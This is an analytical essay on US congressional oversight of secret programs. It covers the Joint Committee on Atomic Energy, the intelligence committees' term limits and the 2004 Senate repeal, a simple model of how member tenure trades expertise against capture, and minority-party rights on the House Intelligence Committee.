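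Nieburg also reported that the committee had saved the *Nautilus*, the first nuclear submarine, from hostile admirals. But the committee deferred to another admiral, Hyman Rickover, a close ally who promoted nuclear-powered ships costing billions of dollars. After Symington joined the committee, he was disturbed by what he called "the most unbelievable influence" that Rickover had inside it.

The committee was equally keen on civilian power. It drafted the 1954 law that let private companies own reactors, and Time's *What It Proposes* listed creating a private atomic-power industry as one of the bill's two main aims. Two years later the committee's Democrats, who thought progress was too slow, backed a bill to have the government also build prototype power reactors.

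The Joint Committee also generally defended the Commission's budget when the House Appropriations Committee attacked it in the early years, once by keeping the Senate in session until dawn on the day before adjournment. It refused to respect budget ceilings that ruled out programs it wanted, and from 1957 it used authorization bills to start projects that the executive branch opposed. According to Power Magazine, when members were angry at the Commission, it was generally because they thought it was moving too slowly.

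### The Fermi reactor

A dispute in 1956 is the best evidence that the committee could also guard against danger. A group of companies led by Walker Cisler of Detroit Edison wanted to build a fast breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses, at Lagoona Beach, Michigan. Part of the core of a much smaller experimental breeder had melted the previous November. On June 6 the Commission's expert safety panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, wrote that there was not enough information to be sure the Michigan reactor could run "without public hazard".

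The Commission did not tell the Joint Committee about the warning. It came out on June 29, when Thomas Murray, a commissioner who often clashed with Strauss, read the panel's conclusions to a House Appropriations subcommittee. Murray also went to Senator Clinton Anderson, the Joint Committee's chairman, because he feared the Commission would ignore the warning.

Anderson demanded the letter. The Commission sent it on July 13 with a request to keep it "administratively confidential", and the committee sent it back. Accepting those terms would have made it awkward for Anderson to discuss the danger publicly. On July 16, he told the governor of Michigan what the panel had found.

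The commissioners approved a construction permit anyway, by three votes to one, with Murray opposed. Their staff believed that the companies could solve the safety problems before the reactor needed an operating license, and the permit was conditional on the companies solving them. Anderson accused the Commission of "star chamber" proceedings. His staff then investigated the Commission's licensing system and, after months of resistance, got the commissioners to hand over the safety panel's reports on other reactors. In 1957 the committee secured a law requiring more formal and open licensing procedures.

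This adversarial oversight changed how the Commission worked, but it is weaker evidence of independence than it looks. The committee had not been kept fully informed, despite its right to be, and learned of the warning from a dissenting commissioner and a rival committee's hearing. Anderson and Strauss were also personal enemies, and the Democrats were already attacking Strauss for leaving reactors to private companies. Mazuzan and Walker point out that even the Joint Committee, the only body in a position to oversee the Commission properly, was eager to promote atomic power. Its members could want safer reactors to protect the industry, which a bad accident would have hurt.

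The committee handled radiation similarly. In 1957 and 1959 it held public hearings on fallout from bomb tests, which put scientists' disagreements on the record. Such hearings informed the public about a danger without committing members to slow the program that caused it.

### Controlling an agency and doubting its mission

Overseers control an agency when they can make it do what they want, and doubt its mission when they ask whether it should be doing the work at all, or so fast. The Joint Committee had as much control as any committee in American history, but for most of its life it had almost no doubt about the mission of the agency it oversaw. Green and Rosenthal called the committee's "positive sense of mission" its essence, more than its unusual structure.

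Public quarrels and demands for documents mostly show overseers' control over a program. Overseers show doubt about it when they ask for less, such as a smaller budget, a delay or a canceled project. Apart from the Fermi dispute, nearly all of the committee's best-known fights were for more. Green and Rosenthal concluded that the country would almost certainly have invested substantially less in atomic energy if ordinary committees had handled it.

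The usual theories of capture fit this case poorly. In Tirole's model, an agency bribes its supervisor to stay silent, but the Commission had no need to bribe the committee, which already wanted the program to grow. The case also doesn't clearly meet Carpenter and Moss's test, which requires the industry to have pushed policy in its own favor, because the committee did much of the pushing itself. Overseers may fail to ask whether a program is wise even when they can't be bribed or fooled.

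Hardly anyone in Congress outside the committee's eighteen members could raise doubts about the atomic energy program. Other members knew little about atomic energy, could not see the restricted data, and usually received a single bill that the committee and the executive branch had already negotiated. Green and Rosenthal found that when the committee was largely united, Congress almost always followed it. Congress had decided in 1946 to develop atomic energy, and legislators are entitled to support a program that their colleagues voted for. But that did not excuse the committee from questioning the program, because the other members were in no position to reconsider their decision.

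### How the monopoly broke up

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones use nuclear power as their main example of a "policy monopoly", in which a small group with a shared outlook controls an issue. In *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), they traced eight issues through decades of press coverage, congressional records and other data. They argue that interests build these monopolies during waves of public enthusiasm, as in the mid-1950s, when Americans expected atomic electricity "too cheap to meter". The monopolies can last for decades, then collapse quickly when the public comes to see the issue differently and opponents find other institutions that will listen. *Agenda Dynamics and Policy Subsystems* (1991) uses the term "subsystem collapse" for this process, in which groups that do not generally support the industry break into policymaking.

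By the early 1970s critics were complaining that the Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Some of the committee's members began to share these concerns, and the committee lost the unity that had made it hard to beat. In 1973 the Commission's new chair, Dixy Lee Ray, succeeded in reorganizing the agency's staff without the committee's consent.

Other legislators also resented how little they knew. In 1974 Symington sponsored a bill to require the committee's members to report to their chambers every year on nuclear weapons and energy. The Office of Management and Budget's *Enrolled Bill S. 3802* (1974), a memo advising President Ford to sign it, noted that many members of Congress felt inadequately informed. The Atomic Energy Commission saw little need for the bill because it thought plenty of information was already available to members.

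That fall Ford signed a law splitting the Commission, the committee's partner, into a Nuclear Regulatory Commission to oversee safety and an Energy Research and Development Administration to take over research and production. The committee also lost part of its jurisdiction on October 8, when the House gave its Interior Committee a role in overseeing civilian nuclear energy. In 1976 the advocacy group Common Cause called the Joint Committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry", and in January 1977 the House's Democratic majority stripped the committee of its power.

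Congress formally abolished the Joint Committee in 1977. According to the legislative history printed with U.S. Congress' *Public Law 95-110* (1977), the Senate passed the bill on March 31, the two chambers agreed on a final text on August 5, and it became law on September 20. The law preserved the duty to keep Congress "fully and currently informed" but extended it to every committee with jurisdiction over the subject, so no single group of members would again have an exclusive right to the information.

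The public half of the program led to the committee's abolition. People could see the power plants and organize against them, and their complaints gave other committees a reason to claim jurisdiction. If the committee had overseen only secret weapons work, its critics would have had much less information to use against it.

### Why the 9/11 Commission admired it

In 2004 the 9/11 Commission offered the Joint Committee as a model for overseeing intelligence. It gave few reasons, but the committee had clear strengths. Members knew the subject, had good staff and learned of many decisions while they could still change them. They could authorize money, and officials could not play the House and Senate against each other. Long service also helped, because a committee of newcomers might not have known what to ask for in the Fermi dispute, or had the confidence to send the Atomic Energy Commission's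 letter back.

All this is good evidence that the committee was effective. But much of the praise is for what the program achieved, such as submarines, weapons and reactors, and a committee can help a program succeed without testing whether it is safe or worth the money. The 9/11 Commission was worried that intelligence oversight was weak and scattered. The Joint Committee's powers address that problem, but they would not by themselves make members willing to say that a program should stop.

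Congress probably could not recreate those powers by copying the law, either. The resolutions that set up the two intelligence committees use the same phrase, "fully and currently informed", yet neither committee has had nearly as much control over an agency as the Joint Committee had. Nieburg attributed the Joint Committee's success to presidents who were unable or unwilling to resist it. The Congressional Research Service adds that one party always controlled both chambers while the committee existed, so nobody knows how it would have worked if different parties had controlled the House and Senate.

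## The Senate's eight-year term limit and its repeal in 2004

Senators designing an intelligence committee in 1976 had the example of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, where some members had served for thirty years. They chose instead to limit terms on the new committee. The *United States Senate Manual* for 2001–2002 records that no senator could sit on it for "more than eight years of continuous service". Service before January 1977 did not count, so nobody could reach the limit until January 1985. The Senate also wanted a third of the members to be new in each two-year Congress, as far as practicable.

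The rotation target, which called for replacing a third of the members in each Congress, was stricter than the eight-year limit. It meant average service of six years, while under the limit alone, if everyone stayed the full eight years, only about a quarter of the seats would turn over in each Congress. But party leaders could ignore the target because it applied only "as far as practicable."

The Senate Committee on Rules and Administration's *Proposed Standing Committee on Intelligence Activities* (1976) describes an earlier draft that would have limited both members and staff to six years. The Senate instead gave members eight years and dropped the limit on staff, so aides, many of whom had come from the agencies, could stay longer than the members.

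The founders worried most about familiarity, which came up in the floor debate, reprinted by the Congressional Research Service, over where members should come from. The bill reserved eight of seventeen seats for the four committees that already dealt with intelligence (Appropriations, Armed Services, Foreign Relations and Judiciary) and barred their members from the other nine. Senator Howard Cannon moved to cut the committee to fifteen and open the remaining seven seats to any senator. Senator Robert Morgan objected that this would return control to the committees that had been in charge during the abuses. Cannon replied that eight of the eleven members of the Church Committee, which had just exposed those abuses, came from the same four committees. The final resolution followed Cannon's plan.

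Cannon had a good point, because senators from the old, comfortable committees had just carried out the toughest investigation the agencies had ever faced. But the Church Committee was temporary, and Morgan noted that it had a special purpose and a much larger staff. Its members did not have to keep working with the CIA for another ten years. A term limit is meant to give members of a permanent committee some of that freedom.

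### The case for longer service

The fullest official argument over the limits is in *IC21*, a 1996 staff study by the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence. It gives the familiar worry that overseers would grow "too cozy" with the agencies, along with some less familiar reasons for limits. Long-serving members might steer intelligence spending to their home districts. Rotation also spreads knowledge through a chamber where most members cannot read the files, because former committee members know what to ask when they hear an implausible claim on the floor. About twenty House members in 1996 had previously served on the committee, including three former chairmen.

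The study countered that members spent much of their six or eight years learning the subject and then had to leave. In the 1993–1994 Congress, 11 of the House committee's 19 members were new, and the committee had had six chairmen since 1985. Inexperienced members rely on the staff, who know the history. The staff wrote the study, so they were recommending a change that would have reduced their own influence, which makes the argument more credible.

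Ending term limits was meant to make members more expert, but also to make relations with the agencies more normal. The study argued that overseers should be advocates for the agencies as well as adversaries, and it expressed concern that treating intelligence as a special case encouraged an "overly adversarial" approach. Anyone who wants an adversarial committee has reason to be wary of this part of the argument.

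Bob Graham, a former chairman of the Senate committee, told a similar story about learning. He said that mastering the basics usually "exhausts half" of an eight-year term, according to Zegart. She counted how many members served at least five Congresses, or ten years, between 1975 and 2008:

| Committee | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 15% | 5% |
| Armed Services | 30% | 32% |
| Banking | 31% | 23% |

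The longest-serving member of the House Intelligence Committee spent twelve years there, compared with thirty on House Armed Services.

Fifteen percent of the Senate committee's members served ten years despite the eight-year limit, which was possible for three reasons. The rule did not count service in 1976, so a founding member who left on time in January 1985 had sat in five Congresses. It covered only continuous service, so senators could leave and come back. The Senate also repealed the limit in 2004, before the end of the period Zegart studied.

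Her figures show that the intelligence committees had fewer veterans, but not that veterans are better overseers. Just Security's *For House, Senate National Security Committees, Stopgaps for Term Limits*, which argues for ending the House limit, cites research by the political scientists Craig Volden and Alan Wiseman as evidence that experience helps. They found that representatives usually become more effective over time, meaning better able to sponsor bills and get them passed, especially as committee chairs. A member who gets on well with an agency may find it easier to pass an intelligence bill, and so could score higher on this measure because of the closeness that term limits are meant to prevent.

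### What the Senate changed in October 2004

In 2004 the 9/11 Commission recommended that members "serve indefinitely" on the intelligence committees. It also wanted each committee to be much smaller, with perhaps seven or nine members, so a few people would have held these seats for a long time.

In May 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee approved an authorization bill with a clause repealing its own eight-year term limit. Its chairman, Pat Roberts, presented the repeal as a step toward better oversight, according to Government Executive's *Senate intelligence panel approves authorization bill*. Roberts also had a personal stake, since he had joined the committee in 1997 and the limit would have forced him to leave in January 2005. The Armed Services Committee recommended deleting the clause.

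The repeal instead came through a working group of 22 senators, led by Mitch McConnell and Harry Reid, that took up the 9/11 Commission's advice on Congress. Senator Trent Lott introduced S.Res. 445 on October 1, the Rules Committee approved it 12 to 0 four days later, and the Senate passed it 79 to 6 on October 9. We can infer little from the vote about what senators thought of term limits, because they were voting on a large package. The Congressional Research Service's *S.Res. 445* (2004) summarizes the package, and the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 445* (2004) gives the details.

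Besides ending the limit, the U.S. Senate made these changes to the committee, effective January 2005:

- It cut the committee from seventeen members to at most fifteen, with a one-seat majority.
- The two party leaders gained the power to choose the chairman and vice chairman. Previously, all the majority party's senators had elected the chairman, and all the minority party's senators the vice chairman.
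- Each member got a personally chosen aide on the committee's staff, and the vice chairman got control of at least 40 percent of the money for personnel.
- The committee had to set up a subcommittee on oversight and report to the Senate at least quarterly.
- The committee joined the Senate's "A" list of major committees. Senators may normally sit on only two of these, though ten of the committee's seventeen members already sat on three.

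Some of these changes plausibly made the committee more independent, and others gave party leaders more control over it. The Senate also told its Appropriations Committee to create an intelligence subcommittee, which had still not met when Zegart wrote in 2011.

### The House limit still stands

Unlike the Senate, the House still limits how long members may serve on its intelligence committee. The *Rules of the House of Representatives* for the 2025–2026 Congress bar members from serving on the committee in more than four of any six successive Congresses, not counting service for less than a full session. The limit does not apply to the chair or the senior minority member, or to the Speaker and minority leader, who belong to the committee without a vote.

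The House adopted the four-in-six formula in 1995. At first, the chair and senior minority member could serve only one extra term, but in 2003 the House lifted the limit for both. House Republicans' own rules still limit them to three consecutive terms as chair or senior minority member, while House Democrats have no equivalent rule.

The rule lets a member serve eight years, sit out four and return for another eight, so a member can spend two-thirds of a long career on the committee. *IC21* reports that the House had also overridden its limit several times by 1996 to keep experienced members. Critics thought that leaving and returning broke the spirit of the rule, but the practice brought back people who knew the subject and wanted to serve.

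### Do limits survive because members want to leave?

Zegart doubts that fear of capture explains why the limits lasted. Congress has never applied the same logic to the armed services committees, which also work closely with the agencies they oversee. It also kept the limits for years after its own staff recommended ending them. She argues that Congress kept them because intelligence work wins no votes, and limits let members move on to committees that do more for their constituents. She points out that senators with top leadership posts made up 73 percent of the Senate Intelligence Committee in 1987 but 33 percent in 2007. Most members of the House Intelligence Committee left within four years, well before any limit forced them out.

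Even if all this is true, it doesn't refute the case for limits. A rule that members keep for selfish reasons can still weaken friendships between overseers and agencies. The comparison with the armed services committees is also weaker than it looks, because reporters, contractors' rivals and veterans' groups watch the Pentagon and can embarrass a committee that has become too lenient. A committee working in secret has fewer outside checks, so it needs an internal one more. Alternatively, perhaps the armed services committees should have term limits too.

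If the limits were convenient for senators, as Zegart's explanation implies, it is also odd that 79 of them voted in 2004 for a package that ended the limits. Members who want to leave the committee can usually ask for another assignment, so a limit mostly affects those who want to stay. They are likely to include both the agencies' best-informed critics and their strongest supporters.

Zegart's evidence shows that term limits cannot be the main protection against capture. If most House members leave within four years, the limit never affects them, and many will not have had time to become experts either. Michael Hayden, the former CIA director, told her, "Term limits are stupid." He may have been tired of explaining the basics to newcomers, but an agency that had won over its senior overseers would also want them to stay.

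### Why the repeal makes a poor experiment

The Senate dropped its term limit in 2005 and the House kept one, while both committees oversaw the same agencies. This difference seems at first to provide a useful experiment. A researcher could measure how much each committee's behavior changed after 2005, using subpoenas, say, or votes to cut programs, and subtract the House's change from the Senate's. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, would remove the effect of anything that influenced both committees equally, such as a war or a new president.

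Comparing the Senate with the House before and after the repeal would not work well. The Senate changed its committee's staffing, size and leadership on the same day that it ended the limit, so nobody could tell which change mattered. The House committee was changing too. The House had exempted the chair and senior minority member from its own limit in 2003, and it enlarged the committee from 18 to 21 members in January 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Select Committee on Intelligence* (2005). Party control of the two chambers also changed at different times in later years, which would affect the comparison because a committee tends to be harder on a president from the other party.

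The repeal also took effect slowly. Only four senators, three Republicans and one Democrat, were due to leave in January 2005. A senator who joined that month would have been unaffected until 2013, by which time leaks about surveillance had given both committees a new reason to act. The best outcomes to measure, such as classified votes and objections in closed meetings, are mostly unavailable. A researcher could fairly easily find out whether senators stayed longer after 2005, but not whether staying longer changed how they treated the agencies.

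### Who would have had to leave

One can also judge the repeal by which senators the old rule would have removed. The table applies that rule to five prominent members, assuming the Senate would have granted no waivers.

| Senator | Joined | Would have left | What the senator did after that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pat Roberts | 1997 | January 2005 | Chaired the committee until 2007 |
| Dianne Feinstein | 2001 | January 2009 | Chaired it from 2009 and led its study of CIA interrogation |
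| Ron Wyden | 2001 | January 2009 | Warned the public about secret surveillance |
| Saxby Chambliss | 2003 | January 2011 | Became vice chairman and opposed the interrogation study's conclusions |
| Richard Burr | 2007 | January 2015 | Became chairman, having also opposed the study |

The eight-year limit would have removed both critics and defenders of the agencies. Without the repeal, Feinstein could not have led the interrogation study as chair, and Wyden would have left the committee before he gave his best-known warnings. Roberts, Chambliss and Burr, who were generally more protective of the agencies, would also have had to leave. These five well-known senators are not a representative sample, and we cannot know who would have replaced them.

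Feinstein, Chambliss and Burr each became their party's leader on the committee in the same month that the old limit would have removed them. Party leaders evidently preferred to give the top posts to members with about eight years' experience. The limit would have forced them to choose newer members, who would have known less but might also have had fewer ties to the agencies.

A senator can also criticize one secret program and defend another. Feinstein fought the CIA over interrogation but defended the National Security Agency's collection of telephone records. If she was captured at all, it was only on the telephone records program, and her length of service cannot explain the difference.

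The rule limited only continuous service, so Wyden could in principle have returned after a break if his party's leader had reappointed him. A term limit lets leaders get rid of a troublesome member without having to remove them.

### How long is too long?

The choice of term limit depends on how quickly members learn and how quickly they lose their independence. A simple model with made-up numbers shows how the two interact. Suppose that after *t* years a member can spot a problem with probability 1 − e^(−*t*/4), which is 63 percent after four years and roughly fits Graham's remark. Suppose also that the member is willing to pursue the problem with probability e^(−*t*/*c*), where a larger *c* means a slower loss of independence. Willingness falls by half in about eight years if *c* = 12 and in about twenty-eight years if *c* = 40.

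A member is useful only when both things happen, so usefulness in year *t* is

(1 − e^(−*t*/4)) × e^(−*t*/*c*).

If every member serves exactly *T* years, average usefulness over that time is

[*c*(1 − e^(−*T*/*c*)) − *k*(1 − e^(−*T*/*k*))] / *T*, where *k* = 4*c*/(4 + *c*).

| Years served | Fast capture (*c* = 12) | Slow capture (*c* = 40) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
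| 12 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| 30 | 0.27 | 0.58 |

The best limit is between ten and eleven years if capture is fast and about twenty if it is slow. The Senate's eight-year rule is close to the best in the first case but loses about a sixth of the available usefulness in the second. Twelve years is a reasonable compromise when it's unclear which case applies, since it comes within about 6 percent of the best result in both. Four years of service is too short in either case, which suggests that House members leaving early may do more harm than the House's term limit.

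The model assumes that members work alone. On a real committee, a veteran who spots a problem can tell a newcomer who is willing to press it, so a committee with both may do better than the averages suggest. This supports staggered rotation, which the Senate's one-third target was supposed to provide.

Nobody appears to have measured how fast members of cleared committees lose their independence. The closest evidence comes from company auditors, who also depend on the cooperation of the people they check. *Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports* (2002), by Van Johnson, Inder Khurana and Kenneth Reynolds, found worse financial reports when an audit firm had served a client for two or three years than when it had served for four to eight, and no decline in quality at nine years or more. This suggests that any capture is slow, although the study measured the tenure of firms,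 which can change the people on the job while keeping the client.

In *Audit Partner Tenure and Audit Quality* (2006), Peter Carey and Roger Simnett studied individual audit partners in Australia, who are more like committee members than audit firms are. Partners who had been with a client for more than seven years were less likely to warn that a troubled company might fail, but another measure, based on unusual accounting adjustments, showed no such decline. So the evidence for fast capture is mixed even among auditors. Auditors' clients also pay them, while a senator's salary does not depend on the CIA.

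The model also assumes that every member arrives fully willing to object. Many members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy were enthusiasts from the start, and if the same leaders had kept choosing from the same states, a term limit would have replaced them with other enthusiasts. If new members are only half as willing to object, every number in the table falls by half. That is a bigger loss than the one from setting an eight-year limit when twenty years would be best, so who picks the members may matter more than how long they serve.

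## Choosing members and protecting the minority on the House Intelligence Committee

Under House rules, the Speaker, who leads the majority party, appoints the members of every select committee, including the Intelligence Committee, and may remove them at any time. By custom, the minority leader proposes the minority's members and the Speaker accepts them, but the rules don't require this. The Speaker has less power over standing committees, because the whole House elects their members and must vote to remove one.

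In the Senate, each party's leader recommends that party's committee members, and the president pro tempore, a largely ceremonial officer, appoints them. Since 2005, the leaders have also chosen the chairman and vice chairman. Unlike the Speaker, neither leader has the power under S.Res. 400 to remove members. The vice chairman comes from the minority and presides when the chairman is away, even if other majority members are present.

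When the House debated creating its committee in 1977, some members wanted to copy the Senate's 9-to-8 party split. Representative John Rhodes, the Republican leader, said that anything less balanced would "blatantly politicize the committee". The House chose a larger majority anyway. *Enhancing Congressional Intelligence Committee Effectiveness* (2019), a working paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security, proposed a one-seat majority and a minority vice chairman for the House committee. It also recommended that each party's leader approve the other party's choice for its top post on the committee.

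A narrow majority helps the minority only if someone in the majority is willing to cross party lines, as CNAS conceded. In 2019, when the split was 13 to 9, the minority needed three defectors to win a vote with everyone present. With the current split of 15 to 12 it needs two, and with a one-seat majority it would need one.

### What the minority can do alone

Minority members can therefore count only on powers that don't require winning a vote. The table compares these powers on the two committees, using the current rules of the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence, the Senate committee's rules as printed in the Congressional Record, and each chamber's general rules.

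| Action | House committee | Senate committee |
|---|---|---|
| Open an investigation | Only the chair can approve one, after consulting the senior minority member | Five senators can ask either the chairman or the vice chairman to authorize one |
| Issue a subpoena | The chair can do it alone after consulting, or the committee can vote | The committee must authorize it; the chairman or vice chairman can then issue it |
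| Block a subpoena | The minority cannot | The minority must win the committee vote |
| Call witnesses | The minority can demand at least one day of its own witnesses at a hearing | The Senate's general rules give minorities a similar right |
| See documents | Members see what the committee receives, with exceptions the chair can accept | Members see everything the committee receives |
| Dissent in writing | Any member can add views to a committee report | Any member can add views to a committee report |
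| Start disclosure | Any member can ask the committee to consider alerting the House; a majority decides | Any member can demand a vote on disclosure; a majority decides |

The House and Senate committees differ most over investigations. The House chair can end one at will after notifying the senior minority member. If five senators ask and the vice chairman agrees, the Senate rule appears to let the minority open an inquiry that the chairman opposes. But the inquiry could not compel anyone to testify without a committee vote.

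House minority members have some useful procedural rights once the chair has decided to act. If the chair orders a deposition, a sworn interview usually held in private, the majority and minority question the witness in alternating rounds of up to an hour each. Any member can demand a recorded vote, and the committee must post the names and an unclassified description on its website within two business days (votes to close a proceeding are exempt). But the minority can call witnesses only if the chair holds a hearing, so a chair can keep a subject off the agenda by never scheduling one.

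Only the full House can authorize enforcement of a House committee's subpoena, according to *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 119th Congress* (2025), a guide by the law firm Covington. Even if the minority could issue subpoenas alone, it would still need the majority's votes or a cooperative witness to get an answer.

The Senate committee's vice chairman also has several vetoes. The committee's auditors can examine an agency's program only if the chairman and vice chairman both approve, and the two must normally agree before members share secrets with outsiders who are not on a standard list. Either can refuse to shorten the usual fourteen-day wait before a vote on a nominee. These joint powers force the parties to talk, but a vice chairman friendly to an agency can also use them to stop an audit the chairman wants.

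### The rival memos of 2018

These protections matter little when the majority and the president want the same thing, as the House committee's recent history shows. In January 2018 the committee's Republican staff wrote a four-page memo accusing the FBI of misleading the secret court that approves intelligence wiretaps. The FBI had obtained warrants to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. According to the memo, the applications relied heavily on a dossier by Christopher Steele, a former British spy, without properly telling the judges that Trump's Democratic opponents had paid for it.

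The committee's Democrats, led by Adam Schiff, wrote a ten-page reply defending the FBI. On January 29 the Republican majority, under chairman Devin Nunes, voted to publish its own memo but not yet the reply. The FBI publicly warned that the Republican memo left out important facts. Trump approved the memo's release on February 2.

The committee then voted unanimously to publish the Democratic memo too, but Trump objected that it contained sensitive material. A redacted version came out on February 24, so the public had only the Republicans' account for 22 days. Although the Democrats had used every right they had, including drafting a dissent, Republicans still controlled when the public could read it.

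House rules, like the Senate's, give the president five days to object after a committee votes to release a secret. This procedure makes sense if a committee wants to expose something the president would rather hide. But in 2018 the president's allies on the committee wanted to publish material that helped him, so his right to object restrained only the minority.

The Republican memo was right that the Page applications had serious problems. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, identified 17 significant errors or omissions in them and found that Steele's reporting had played a central role in the decision to seek the first warrant. These findings undermined the Democrats' assurance that the FBI had not abused the process. Horowitz also found that the FBI had adequate grounds to open its wider investigation of the Trump campaign, and he found no evidence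 that political bias had led it to do so. The Republicans' partisan motive for reading the files skeptically helped them see a fault that Democrats had their own partisan reason to excuse.

But the Republicans' suspicion was mostly limited to the case that involved their own president. On January 11, 2018, the House voted to renew Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government collect foreigners' communications, including those with Americans, without individual warrants. Nunes and Schiff were then fighting bitterly over the surveillance of one man, but both voted to renew this program, which affected far more people, and against an amendment requiring warrants for searches of Americans' messages.

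### Removing Schiff and Swalwell

Republicans won back the House in the 2022 election. In January 2023 the new Speaker, Kevin McCarthy, refused to reappoint Schiff and Eric Swalwell, another California Democrat, to the committee. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, had asked him to reappoint both.

McCarthy wrote to Jeffries that Democrats had misused the committee over the previous four years and that he would not put partisan loyalty ahead of national security. He accused Schiff of misleading the public about Trump's ties to Russia. He objected to Swalwell because of his past association with a suspected Chinese agent, who had helped raise money for Swalwell's 2014 campaign. McCarthy said someone with that history could not get a security clearance in a private job.

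The Democrats called the removals political revenge. Schiff had led the House's first impeachment case against Trump, and in 2021 the Democratic majority had taken two Republicans off their committees over violent or conspiratorial statements. Swalwell had cut off contact with the suspected agent after the FBI warned him about her, and the bureau had not accused him of wrongdoing. The House Ethics Committee closed its inquiry into him in May 2023 without taking action.

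The charge against Swalwell at least concerned a security risk, which can be a legitimate reason to keep someone away from secrets. McCarthy's case against Schiff was mostly about how Schiff had done his job. The Speaker can exclude a difficult overseer much as a clearance system could, but without a background investigation or a right of appeal.

McCarthy had a harder time removing Ilhan Omar, a Democrat, from the Foreign Affairs Committee. That is a standing committee, so he needed a House vote, and some Republicans hesitated until he offered language about due process for future removals. The House removed Omar on February 2 by 218 votes to 211. A similar vote would not have saved Schiff's seat if Republicans had stayed together, but it would have made each of them take responsibility for the decision and given a few doubters some bargaining power.

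Removing Adam Schiff gave Republicans little immediate protection because Joe Biden, a Democrat, was president. It damages oversight because a member who leads a tough investigation of one president now has to consider losing their committee seat when that president's party takes the House. The Justice Department had also secretly obtained Schiff's and Eric Swalwell's communications records during Trump's first term.

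### Who the chair answers to

A Speaker can also change the committee by adding members or replacing the chair. In June 2024 Speaker Mike Johnson appointed two Trump allies, Ronny Jackson and Scott Perry. The FBI had seized Perry's phone in 2022 while investigating efforts to overturn the 2020 election. Perry promised real oversight instead of what he called blind obedience to the agencies. He was less likely than most members to be won over by the FBI, but he also had a personal grievance against an agency he would oversee.

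In January 2025, days before Trump's second inauguration, Johnson replaced the committee's Republican chair, Mike Turner, with Rick Crawford. Turner also lost his seat on the committee. He told a reporter that Johnson had mentioned concerns from Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida home. Johnson denied that Trump had made the decision and said that the committee needed a fresh start. Jeffries called the removal unjustified.

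Turner strongly supported Section 702 and military aid to Ukraine, and the committee's Democrats generally found him easy to work with. A critic of the agencies could plausibly say he was too close to them, while a critic of Trump could say the House was removing a chair who might resist the president. Both could be true, and Johnson's stated reason does not show whether either is. The Speaker needed no vote to remove Turner, so colleagues who value a chair's independence cannot protect one who displeases the Speaker.

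CNAS's proposal for mutual approval might have prevented some of this. Nancy Pelosi, who led the Democrats in 2017, would probably have objected to Nunes as chair, and McCarthy would certainly have objected to Schiff in 2019. But a Speaker could also use the right of approval to block the minority's most determined investigator, which is close to what McCarthy did in 2023. Leaders might agree on people whom neither party fears, and the agencies may also prefer such people. Letting the minority leader alone choose and remove the minority's members would protect troublesome overseers better, though not from their own leader.

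### Briefings for one party

Committee rights can also fail when the executive branch bypasses the committee. In the fall of 2025, the U.S. military was attacking boats that the administration said were carrying drugs from Latin America. On October 29, officials gave a group of Republican senators a classified briefing on the strikes and their legal basis, without inviting any Democrats. Mark Warner, the Senate Intelligence Committee's vice chairman, called the exclusion "indefensible and dangerous". The administration answered that it had already briefed members of both parties on the strikes several times. On November 5, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth briefed congressional leaders from both parties.

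The earlier briefings weaken the complaint that Democrats knew nothing, but they do not explain why officials left Democrats out of this one. The rule that every senator on the committee can see every paper the committee receives did not help them either, because the officials were talking to selected senators rather than to the committee. Members who support a president can leave such a meeting with arguments the other side has had no chance to test.

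Congress could reduce the incentive by writing into law that a briefing to one party does not count as informing Congress. The law on covert action already works roughly this way, since even the narrowest notice it allows goes to leaders of both parties. Military strikes come under different reporting rules.

### Capture by the agency and capture by the president's party

Either an agency or the president's party can capture a committee, and the two problems need different remedies. A majority captured by the president's party protects the president. It may ignore abuses by an agency that obeys him or attack an agency that doesn't.

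The difference showed in 2025 and 2026, when the administration fired or forced out hundreds of intelligence officers. At least two were analysts who had worked on an assessment that contradicted White House policy on Venezuela. A committee loyal to the agencies would have protested loudly. The Republican-run Congress instead gave the state of the agencies little scrutiny, according to *House Democrats to investigate Trump’s handling of US spy agencies* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times.

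Jim Himes, the House committee's senior Democrat, told Reuters that he had reviewed an official survey showing that intelligence staff had begun to feel political pressure in 2025. He said he was also trying to get other internal reports declassified. But he could not subpoena the officials responsible or open a committee investigation, and he had a right to call witnesses only if Chairman Crawford held a hearing on the subject.

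Rights held by the minority party as a group would have helped Himes, because the party's members had a reason to use them. The Senate rule on opening investigations gives the minority one such right, and a limited minority subpoena power would be stronger. The minority also needs its own expert staff to make use of what it obtains.

Party rights do much less when an agency has won over members of both parties. The minority's leader may then agree with the chair, and neither will call hostile witnesses. A lone dissenter needs individual rights, such as the right to see every document, force a recorded vote, add written views and ask for disclosure. Both committees grant most of these. A dissenter can use them to create a record, which might matter later if the program goes wrong, even if the record stays classified until then.

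In April 2024, with Section 702 due to expire, the House considered an amendment that would have required a warrant, with some exceptions, to search data collected under the law for Americans' messages. Turner and Himes, the two parties' leaders on the House Intelligence Committee, again took the same side, opposing the amendment. Its main supporters included Jim Jordan and Jerrold Nadler, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Judiciary Committee. The amendment failed on a tie, 212 to 212.

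One of the most serious challenges to a surveillance program in years came from outside the cleared committee and had support in both parties. The public already knew a good deal about Section 702, and the Judiciary Committee had authority over it. If other committees had been unable to study the program, the agreement between Turner and Himes would probably have settled the debate. They may well have been right that a warrant rule would sacrifice too much intelligence. Still, when both parties' leaders on the committee support a program, even generous minority rights will not provide anyone to argue against it.

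### Party rivalry as a source of opposition

Many people regard partisanship as the House committee's main problem. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2018 that one school of thought considers bipartisanship the most important factor in effective oversight. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) agreed, and argued that bipartisanship would help the public trust the intelligence agencies.

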